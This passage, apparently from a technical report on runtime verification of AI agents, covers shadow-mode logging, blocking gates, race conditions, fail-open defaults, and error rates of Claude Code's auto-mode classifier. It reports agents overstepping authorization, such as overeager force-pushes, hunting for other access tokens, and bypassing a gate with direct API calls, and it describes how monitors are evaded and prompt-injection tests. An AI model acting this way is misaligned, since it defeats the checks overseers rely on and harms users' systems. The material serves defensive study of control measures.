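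The log may not contain every score. AWS's workflow description has the policy emitting a score for every request, but AWS defines the score metric as covering policies that matched. If the definition is right, a policy with a threshold of 0.7 leaves no scores below 0.7 in the log, so nobody can tell whether 0.65 would have been better. A team can avoid the problem with two LOG_ONLY policies, one with a threshold near zero to collect scores and one with the proposed threshold to count flips.

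People also have to look at calls with low scores, because the harmful calls among them are the verifier's misses. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 10,000 calls and reviewers label 100 from each of three score bands:

| Score | Calls | Harmful in the sample of 100 | Estimated harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 800 | 10 | 80 |
| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 1 | 90 |

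A threshold of 0.8 would have a precision of 90% but would catch only 180 of about 350 harmful calls, or 51%. Lowering it to 0.2 would catch 260, or 74%, but precision would fall to 26%. Neither threshold would catch the estimated 90 harmful calls in the lowest band, and that estimate depends on one harmful call in the sample. If the sample had not included that call, the reviewers would have greatly underestimated the miss rate.

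AWS suggests sampling from the score ranges 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 1.0. This gives a team a rough sense of what the scores mean, but to calculate error rates, the team also needs samples from 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.8.

### False alarms and the fate of flagged actions

Shadow mode is most useful for measuring false alarms. The traffic is real, so it includes odd phrasings and approved exceptions that a benchmark's designers wouldn't think of, and each action comes from the agent the shop uses. If reviewers find that 40 of 50 flagged refunds were legitimate, they can estimate precision at 20% for this shop, given its own rate of harmful actions.

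Shadow mode also shows what happened after the flagged actions. A blocking controller stops those actions, so nobody can observe their outcomes, just as a bank never learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. In shadow mode, the $900 refund goes out, and a week later the shop may find that the customer had returned a faulty camera and a manager had approved the full amount, or that she kept the camera. Either way, the shop can judge the verdict using evidence independent of the rule that produced it.

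Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend comparing shadow verdicts with an organization's existing practice, because mismatches reveal ambiguous policies and kinds of action that no rule covers. Their verifier sends unfamiliar actions to a person for review, so frequent reviews of the same kind of action suggest that a rule is missing.

A test that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran on invented cases illustrates why people who didn't write the rules should do the labeling. Two annotators independently judged 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules, without seeing any system's verdicts, and agreed on all of them. They would have allowed 80. VeriWeave sent 30 of those 80 to review, and it allowed none of the other 70. The researchers report a false-review rate of 20%, which is 30 of all 150 scenarios. As a share of the 80 harmless scenarios, the false positive rate is 37.5%. The provisional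 labels from development had also marked those 30 scenarios for review, so a comparison with those labels would have found no false alarms among them.

Some flagged actions have no visible outcome. If an agent shares a confidential file, for example, nobody may ever notice, and a reviewer has to judge the action from the record alone. Shadow traffic may also contain very few harmful actions, or none, in which case it provides plenty of evidence about false alarms but almost none about misses.

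### What happens after the first block

Shadow mode cannot measure how much harm enforcement would prevent, because the agent never receives a refusal and the record doesn't show what it would have done after one. The $900 refund was $400 over the limit, but refusing it might not have saved $400. A manager might have approved the full amount, or the agent might have found another way to pay it. Adding up the excess amounts in flagged refunds therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the savings from enforcement.

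This also affects later verdicts in the same session. Amazon's engine can apply rules that depend on earlier actions in the session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids money transfers once their sum within five minutes, including the transfer under consideration, reaches a limit. Suppose the shop similarly limits total refunds in a session to $500, and the customer asks first for a refund of $900 and then for a refund of a $40 shipping fee.

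| Proposed refund | Total in shadow mode | Shadow verdict | Total under enforcement | Enforced verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $900 | Block, but the shop pays | $900 | Block |
| $40 | $940 | Block, but the shop pays | $40 | Allow |

The shadow log contains two blocks, but the enforced rule would have produced only one because the session's history would have been different. Under enforcement, AWS records a refused call as an error and the sum counts only authorized requests, so the $900 is not in the total when the agent proposes the $40. The shadow column is based on the assumption that the history includes the $900 refund, since the shop did pay it. The second shadow verdict is correct for a session in which the customer has already received $900, but enforcement would have blocked that refund.

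Even the enforced columns are a guess, because they assume that the agent still moves on to the shipping fee after a refusal. It might offer $500 instead. The rule would allow that, then correctly block the $40 because it would bring the total to $540. The agent might also propose the $900 five more times, resulting in six blocks, or pass the customer to a manager and propose no more refunds. The number of blocks in a shadow log can therefore be higher or lower than the number under enforcement.

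A rule that considers each refund separately avoids part of this problem. With a limit of $500 per refund, the $40 refund is allowed regardless of what came before. The replay of Sentinel's checks on recorded sessions showed that a verifier can give the same verdicts in shadow mode and when blocking if it receives the same calls, but blocking can still change which calls it receives.

Red Hat's SELinux documentation, as quoted in a correction request on Red Hat Bugzilla, describes the same effect with a program that tries to read a directory. In enforcing mode, the program may stop at the first denial, but in permissive mode it goes on to read the files inside, and SELinux logs another denial for each. An administrator who counted those messages could overestimate how many denials to expect in enforcing mode.

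The shadow-mode record of a session is much more reliable up to and including the first block. Until then, shadow mode and enforcement both let every action run, so the agent receives the same results and has the same chances of proposing each next action. The share of sessions with at least one block is therefore a good estimate of the share that enforcement would interrupt. If 75 blocks are spread over 30 of 1,000 sessions, enforcement would have interrupted about 3% of sessions. The other 45 blocks came after enforcement would have changed the session, so they are a poor guide to how many refusals the agent would have received.

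This estimate assumes that the check's delay doesn't change the agent's behaviour and that one session doesn't affect another. The second assumption can easily fail in a shop, because a customer who is refused $900 may try again the next day, while one who received it has no reason to return. In Amazon's product, the refused customer could even get the money in two parts, since AWS warns that these limits apply only within a session and a new session starts again from zero. To find out how agents and customers respond to refusals, some requests have to be refused, either in a simulation or on a small part of the live traffic.

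### Reviewing the logs afterwards

An organization could also skip the shadow verifier and apply its rules to the agent's ordinary logs at the end of the day. Kaptein and colleagues call this *retrospective* evaluation, as opposed to *prospective* evaluation, in which the engine judges an action before it runs. Each of their policies is a function

π<sub>j</sub>(*A*, *P*<sub>i</sub>, *s*\*, Σ),

where *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P*<sub>i</sub> is the path of steps it has completed so far, *s*\* is the proposed next action, and Σ is information shared across all the organization's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. The output of *s*\* is missing from this list because the action hasn't run yet.

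A blocking engine calculates the score from these inputs and then acts on it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting new policies in shadow mode, which they call a "flag-only" period, when the engine calculates and logs the scores without acting on them.

A retrospective reviewer also knows how the action turned out. Suppose an agent proposes to run a script named "cleanup.sh". Before it runs, the verifier may have little more than the name. Afterwards, the log shows that the script deleted 4,000 customer files, and any competent reviewer will flag it. That knowledge is useful for an investigation, but the reviewer's success rate doesn't reliably predict how a blocking controller would perform, because the controller would have to decide without the list of deleted files.

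In principle, a reviewer can leave out the later information and recalculate the earlier verdict. Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same score, partly so that an auditor can reproduce it. But this works only if the log preserved every input as it was at the time, including the shared state. Ordinary application logs often lack some of these inputs, which is a good reason to run the verifier in shadow mode if the organization can.

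A company can't always check an agent's decisions before they take effect. If another firm hosts the agent, the host may provide logs but no point at which the company can attach a check. According to Kaptein and colleagues, the company can then only evaluate decisions retrospectively. This evaluation can raise alerts, support audits and influence which agents the company allows to start new tasks, but it can't satisfy a regulation that requires prevention.

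Log review is also useful when a shadow verifier is running, because some actions never reach the verifier. After a raw web request like the one at PocketOS, the verifier's log might show no problem. The cloud provider's own log records deletions regardless of the route the agent took, so comparing the two logs can reveal actions that bypassed the check.

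## Blocking: holding an action until it is cleared

Unlike a shadow verifier, a blocking controller can stop the $900 refund, but only under several conditions, some of which are easy to overlook.

### How the software holds a call

Usually a wrapper around the tool, or a gateway in front of it, does the holding:

1. The agent proposes the refund. The wrapper receives the call and does not forward it.
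2. The wrapper sends the call and its context to the verifier and waits for a verdict, up to some deadline.
3. If there are several verifiers, a fixed policy combines their verdicts. Under one such policy, a single "block" outweighs any number of "allow" verdicts.
4. The wrapper releases the call, refuses it, replaces it with another, or sends it to a person and keeps holding it until she decides.
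5. It logs the decision and whatever followed.

A replacement action needs checking too. If the wrapper reduces the $900 refund to $500, total refunds may still exceed a limit of $500 per order because the customer has already received $300.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a program that connects verifiers to agents and distinguishes two kinds of event. A *decision event* comes before an operation, and the software holds the operation until the verifiers respond. An *observation event* only reports activity. Even a report that a refund is about to start is an observation event if nothing holds the refund.

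Several verifiers with different information can check an action at the same holding point. Ferrando tried this with an agent that repairs a faulty system and reports on the incident. One verifier required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair, and relied on a label to tell whether a report contained a secret. The other read each report's text and destination. Seven scripted sequences contained 6 unsafe calls and 28 safe ones. Each verifier alone let two unsafe calls through, but together they stopped all six and blocked no safe calls. Ferrando wrote the sequences with these two verifiers in mind, so the result doesn't show how often a real agent would get past them. Holding a call adds little delay by itself, since adding a first verifier that answered immediately took about 0.3 milliseconds per tool call.

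### Attempts and completed effects

After the software refuses a $900 refund, the log contains the attempt, but the shop has paid nothing. A verifier that doesn't distinguish attempted actions from completed ones can prevent the agent from doing anything else. Suppose the rule is that the agent never requests a refund above $500, and the verifier is a monitor of the kind Bollig describes, whose verdict stays "false" once a run has broken the rule. The request broke the rule even though it was refused, so the verdict is "false" for the rest of the session. If the software blocks every action while the verdict is "false", it will refuse every later call, including the $40 shipping refund.

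Ferrando calls this *fail-stop* behaviour. It is reasonable if the shop wants to end a session after one violation, but refusing the $40 refund does not show that the refund was unsafe. A *recoverable gate* checks only whether the current action is acceptable, given the effects already completed. Let *u* be the sequence of completed effects, *x* the pending one, and *L* the set of all acceptable sequences. The gate permits *x* if *ux*, the sequence *u* followed by *x*, is in *L*. A refused $900 refund does not count, as under Amazon's session limits, so *u* stays empty and the $40 refund is acceptable. The $900 attempt remains in a separate audit record.

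Resetting a fail-stop monitor after each refusal can erase facts that the rule depends on, even though it looks like a simpler fix. If the customer had received $300 before the agent proposed the $900, a reset would erase the $300 from the monitor's record, and the gate would permit another $500.

### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate of this kind keeps every completed sequence in *L* under four conditions:

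1. Every effect passes through a point where the software holds the call.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate always checks *x* against the effects that have really been completed.
3. The gate rejects every *x* for which *ux* is outside *L*.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the verifier, really stops the call.

The set *L* must contain the empty sequence and be *prefix-closed*, which means that every beginning of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable. A refund limit of $500 per order qualifies, because leaving out the latest refund never raises the total.

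The proof is by induction. Before the first effect, *u* is empty and therefore in *L*. Now suppose that *u* is in *L* and the agent proposes *x*. If the software blocks *x*, then *u* does not change. If it releases *x*, then *ux* is in *L*, because otherwise the gate would have rejected *x* and the software would have blocked it. By the first condition, no effect can occur by another route, so the completed sequence stays in *L*.

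This argument holds even if the agent is confused or under an attacker's control. It also holds however many false positives the gate produces, since a gate that refuses every refund meets all four conditions. In practice, each condition can fail in a familiar way.

Suppose the agent has a shell and finds the payment service's API key, much as the agent at PocketOS found a token. It refunds $300 with a direct web request that bypasses the gate, then proposes another $300 through the refund tool. The gate permits the second refund because its total for the order is still zero, having missed the first, and the customer receives $600. The first condition is known as *complete mediation*, one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* state it as "Every access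 to every object must be checked for authority." A shop can get much closer to it by giving the payment key only to the gateway.

The second condition fails if the agent proposes two $300 refunds at once, because the gate checks both against a total of zero and approves both. To prevent this, the gate has to check and release each refund in one indivisible step, for example by counting the first $300 as spent as soon as it approves the refund.

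The third condition would fail if the shop added a tool that issues store credit but left the rules covering only refunds. The gateway would hold the tool's calls and pass them to the verifier, but the verifier would allow a $900 credit because no rule covered it. The condition can also fail when the software strips too much from the verifier's input. In one of Ferrando's tests, the agent had approval to report on incident A and tried to report on incident B. With the incident labels in its input, the verifier blocked the report. Without them, it could not distinguish the two incidents and allowed the report. When the verifier received the report calls but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports in the test.

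The fourth condition fails if the verifier times out on the $900 refund and the software runs it anyway.

### Rules that stopping an agent cannot enforce

Even a perfect gate can enforce only some rules. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out a limit in 2000 for any mechanism that monitors the steps of a program and stops it just before a violation. The argument has three parts:

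- The mechanism observes a single run, so each run must obey or break the rule on its own, whatever other runs might have looked like.
- The mechanism has no information about the future, and the run could end at any moment. It must therefore stop a run that breaks the rule so far, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets these requirements is a *safety property*. Informally, it requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs and σ[..*i*] the first *i* steps of a run σ. If σ is not in Γ, then there is some *i* such that σ[..*i*] followed by any continuation is also not in Γ. The $500 limit is a safety property because once a payment exceeds it, no later step can make the run acceptable.

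"The shop eventually pays every approved refund" is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the shop might still pay, so there is never a point at which to stop the run. "Customers cannot learn their fraud score from the agent's replies" is not a safety property either. Whether "your refund will take five days" reveals the score depends on what the agent would have written to a customer with a different score, which a single run doesn't show. The shop could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages to the customer once the agent has read the score. That would prevent the leak but also block many harmless messages.

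Schneider's mechanism terminates the program, whereas an agent usually receives a refusal and carries on. The limit still applies, because Schneider sees no material difference between terminating the program and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one. Schneider also requires isolation, meaning that the program can't alter the mechanism. A verifier doesn't meet this requirement if the agent can edit the file containing the verifier's rules.

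Blocking can't enforce some safety properties either. "The agent answers every refund request within 24 hours" is violated at a definite moment, but stopping the agent can't prevent the violation, because time still passes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) handles such cases by separating actions that a mechanism can control from those it can only observe, much as AgenticRV separates decision events from observation events. A mechanism can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure because it can hold the login, even though it can't control the failure or the passage of time. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units.

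A controller that can hold an action back and insert it later can enforce more rules than one that can only permit or stop actions. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some other rules. Suppose every refund needs a matching entry in the shop's accounts, and the agent proposes the refund first. A controller that can only permit or stop has to refuse the refund, because the agent might never write the entry. One that can delay the refund lets the agent continue and releases the refund together with the entry.

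### The gap between the check and the effect

Ferrando's second condition also covers people and other programs that change the same data. Suppose the verifier reads the order and finds no earlier refunds. Half a second later, an employee refunds $400 by hand, and then the software releases the agent's $300 refund. The verdict was correct for the record the verifier read, but the customer has now received $700. Programmers call this a *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* race.

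Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several defences on a PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. In each trial with a race, a second program changed something after the agent read the data but before the write. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others were harmless, such as a new audit note on the same record.

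The simplest of the four defences is a separate check just before the write. The other three make the check part of the write itself, so nothing can happen between the check and the effect. One blocks the write if anything in the database has changed, another blocks it if this record has changed, and the last re-evaluates the conditions that make the action safe. For a refund, the last would be a single database instruction that records $300 only if the order's refunds, including this one, total no more than $500.

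| Defence | Unsafe writes, all trials | Blocked after a harmless change | Task safely completed, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuse if anything has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Refuse if this record has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Re-evaluate the conditions | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than no check because the researchers timed every change to fall between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the separate check ended in an unsafe write, compared with 66.0% of attempts without a check in one of the busiest settings. Most of the changes came while the agent was "thinking", before the separate check ran. For many shops, a fresh check just before the write may remove most of the risk. But the check in this experiment took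 less than a millisecond, and a language model that takes several seconds to check an action would leave a much longer gap.

Re-evaluating the conditions protects only against the hazards they cover. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, and re-evaluation missed all five. Refusing the action if the record had changed at all stopped three. The other two involved changes elsewhere in the database, such as another job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete. Adding a check for such uses to the deletion instruction worked if the other job had finished registering its use, but failed in all 100 trials in which registration was still in progress. The deletion was safe in every trial only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, so that one waited for the other.

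The defence based on changes to the record compares the record's version number with an expected number. When the agent supplied the expected number in its call, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when the software kept the number from the agent's original read. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had received, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

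### Several checks with one faulty source

A check at the right moment still fails if it reads a wrong record. A second reviewer may miss the error too, because both reviewers may read the same outdated copy of the order and conclude that the shop has refunded nothing. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by some of the same researchers, measured how much a second reviewer helps. Two small language models both had to approve an action before it could run. The first always read a shared copy of the data, and the researchers varied the second reviewer's model and data source. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that both reviewers approved.

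| | Second reviewer reads the same source | Second reviewer reads an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model. When the shared copy was out of date, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals if both used that copy, but only 7.3% if one read an independent source. The benefit shrank when every source was out of date, and two different models using different sources still approved 41.4%.

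The reviewers were models of about four billion parameters, so the absolute figures are weak evidence about stronger reviewers. An independent source also helps only if the reviewer can interpret it, and its advantage disappeared in a test on questions about financial tables. In that test, one reviewer rejected every answer, and the other approved 20% of unsafe answers with the independent source and 17% with the corrupted one.

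Data can still change between a check and the action it clears. Zheng and colleagues ran their checks against a live database in 216 episodes, and in 36 of these another program changed the data after the last check. In those 36, every arrangement that relied only on reviewers made the same 12 unsafe writes. A check inside the write transaction that covered all the conditions allowed no unsafe writes in any of the 216 episodes, and no other method completed more tasks safely. A shop should therefore put as many checks as it can inside the write transaction, such as a check on the refund total. It still needs reviewers to judge what the database can't check, such as whether a customer's photograph shows a faulty camera.

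The same experiment covered a failure that can follow a correct verdict, in which the payment service pays the refund but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the software tries again, the customer may receive two refunds. The usual remedy is to attach an identifier to each request, so the service can recognize a repeat and return the earlier response. With identifiers, none of 96 repeated requests had a duplicate effect.

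### When the verifier crashes or times out

If the verifier fails to return a verdict, a *fail-open* system runs the action and a *fail-closed* system stops it. Only a fail-closed system satisfies Ferrando's fourth condition.

OpenAI's Guardrails is a library that adds checks to programs built on language models. According to its *Quickstart*, if a check fails to run, for example because the configuration contains an invalid model name, the library by default reports that the check found no problem, and the program continues. In strict mode, a check that fails to run raises an error. OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode", but Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for nearly the opposite idea, in which the system denies access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

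If a system fails open by default, a misspelled model name could disable a check on every call, and the results would look like those of a well-behaved agent. A fail-open system therefore needs to log failures separately from "allow" verdicts.

A different setting controls what Guardrails does when a check runs properly and finds a violation in a tool call. By default, the library rejects the call but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A developer can have it halt the agent instead.

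Failing open can be dangerous even if the verifier rarely fails, because the failures may be related to harm. A fraudster who discovers that a very long message makes the verifier time out can get past a fail-open check whenever he likes. Suppose instead that the failures are unrelated to harm. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the verifier fails on 10, there is only about a 10% chance that any of those 10 is harmful, and failing closed would mostly stop harmless work.

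Failing closed can also do damage when it interrupts a job halfway. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old booking and the verifier crashes before approving the new one, the customer has no booking. So it makes sense to set the policy by type of action. A file search could fail open and a refund could fail closed, while the verifier could check a whole rebooking before the agent cancels anything.

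### Removing the call and guiding the agent

A refusal stops one call, but the agent still has its task and may try again. In their work on stale data, Zheng and colleagues told four small models that the software had blocked a write, in cases where no second attempt could be safe. When the message gave only the fact that the record's version had changed and a possibly outdated copy, the models tried again after 48.2% of blocks. This fell to 26.6% when the message included the current record instead. It fell to 5.2% when the message also included the fact that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it included the specific condition and the value found. The gate would stop the repeated attempts anyway, but a specific refusal makes them less common.

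*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) directs the agent before it makes a mistake, using a flowchart of the steps a company's policy requires. Before each reply to the customer, a language model acting as the verifier finds the first incomplete step, and the software passes the agent an instruction to carry it out. If the agent proposes a state-changing call that the flowchart does not yet authorize, the software removes the call and requests new instructions from the verifier.

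After removing a call, this gate stays off until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the instructions and repeats the call will succeed. PolicyGuide also lets calls through if its verifier crashes. It therefore breaks Ferrando's conditions by design, to keep the conversation moving.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with PolicyGuard, their earlier judge that passes or blocks each state-changing call. A GPT-5.4 agent made four attempts at each customer-service task in τ²-bench. The table gives the share of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts.

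| | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The differences between the two verifiers on airline and retail tasks could be due to chance. The telecom difference is much too large for that, and the telecom policy may explain it. More than half of its requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two policies. Much of the agent's work is telling customers which settings to change on their own phones, so a conversation can go wrong without the agent ever making a tool call that a blocking controller could hold.

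Kang and colleagues state as a theorem that an ideal verifier keeps an agent within a procedure if and only if the verifier runs before every action that could be the first to depart from the procedure. The theorem extends complete mediation from tool calls to the agent's messages. PolicyGuide itself doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can take several actions between two runs of the verifier.

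The full system, which combined the flowchart with a separate verifier, solved 67.5% of 40 telecom tasks in all four attempts. An agent with the flowchart in its prompt but no separate verifier solved 32.5%, and a verifier that worked from the original policy text instead of the flowchart reached 35.0%.

Guidance was slightly worse than blocking on tasks where the agent should refuse, which are the ones blocking is meant for. PolicyGuard succeeded in all four attempts at each of the 24 airline tasks of this kind, and PolicyGuide did so on 22. PolicyGuide did better on the tasks that required a permitted change, with 34.6% against PolicyGuard's 19.2%. When simulated customers lied to obtain forbidden changes, they succeeded in about 9% of attempts against PolicyGuide, 13% against PolicyGuard and 20% against the agent alone, but there were only 20 such tasks.

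The two approaches can be combined. A shop could use the flowchart to steer the whole conversation and still hold every refund until the verifier has cleared it. For companies that need stricter control, Kang and colleagues suggest a gate that stays on after the first removal and fail-closed handling of errors.

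## Blocking reviewers in deployed agents and their error rates

For many coding agents, the first blocking controller was the user. The software displays a proposed command and holds it until the user approves or rejects it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a manual mode that works this way, and both companies now also offer a language model that decides in the user's place. Google offers a similar check for agents that companies build themselves.

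### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably safe, so these figures don't prove that nobody reads the prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another one.

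*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Someone who gets five requests can read each one carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless request, they are likely to approve out of habit. A system that asks about more actions can therefore let more harmful ones through. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they were repeated. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but interrupt the agent more often too, so some of them may be supervising the agent instead of approving each action.

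Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge a request. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review were a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

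Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would realistically have no review at all.

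### Which actions auto mode checks

Claude Code's *auto mode* sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect them through version control, which keeps a history of the project.
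3. A model called the classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

The exemption for project files lets an agent change a system's state without the classifier checking the action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the agent's 253 state-changing actions, 36.8% were project edits that never reached the classifier. When an expected command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect as the command.

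The classifier works in two stages. In the fast stage, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the reasoning stage runs on the same input, and the model reasons through the decision before answering. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the software can reuse most of the computation from the fast stage.

The prompt contains more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as sending internal data elsewhere or disabling logs. It also lists exceptions and the systems the user trusts, which by default include only the current code repository. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the PocketOS case, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode should block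 this because those tokens might belong to a different task.

### What the classifier is not shown

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain instructions from an attacker.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, so it can't always tell whether an action is based on real information. If the user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging *overeager* actions, in which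 an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Removing the user's messages as well as the tool results reduced misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Anthropic has since added selected facts that the software collects itself to the classifier's input. Before the agent uploads code, for instance, this input includes whether the destination is public or private. A separate scanner checks tool results for hostile instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

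Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The main agent's instruction looks like a user message to the subagent's classifier, so any delegated task would appear authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and can block it at that point. It also reviews the subagent's actions before returning the results, but this second check only adds a warning.

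After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. The session normally continues, so after a false alarm the agent often only has to try again. After three consecutive refusals, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. If there is no user interface, it ends the process instead.

### The trade between false alarms and misses

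In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both stages, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft. The overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

| | False positive rate, real traffic | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic data theft |
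|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage only reviews calls that the fast stage has flagged, so it can correct a false alarm but not a miss. It removed about 95% of the false alarms, but also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast stage had correctly flagged. With the fast stage alone, an agent making 200 harmless calls would face about 17 refusals, compared with fewer than one under the full system.

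The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample has only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on unnoticed ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorized by the user. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent then proposes a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly authorize it. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

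Consent is harder to judge than danger because it depends on what the user meant, and users rarely spell out every limit. This may also help explain why the reasoning stage adds misses, since a model that thinks longer has more chances to find something that looks like permission. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action.

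### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Few people reviewed permission prompts carefully in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

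| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably contributed to the decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the testers' low catch rate, since they missed about 83% of the commands even early on.

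The gap is large enough that auto mode would probably beat a typical user at spotting obviously dangerous commands. But the testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own projects at risk. The study also provides little evidence about cases where the user's consent is ambiguous, which is where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

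Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

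This is weaker evidence than the study with testers because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work or habits. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall without any reduction in harm.

Two outside organizations tested auto mode against attacks. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never received. Across both sets of attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the set Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks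 the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions in tool results could take over an agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times for each model.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
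| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
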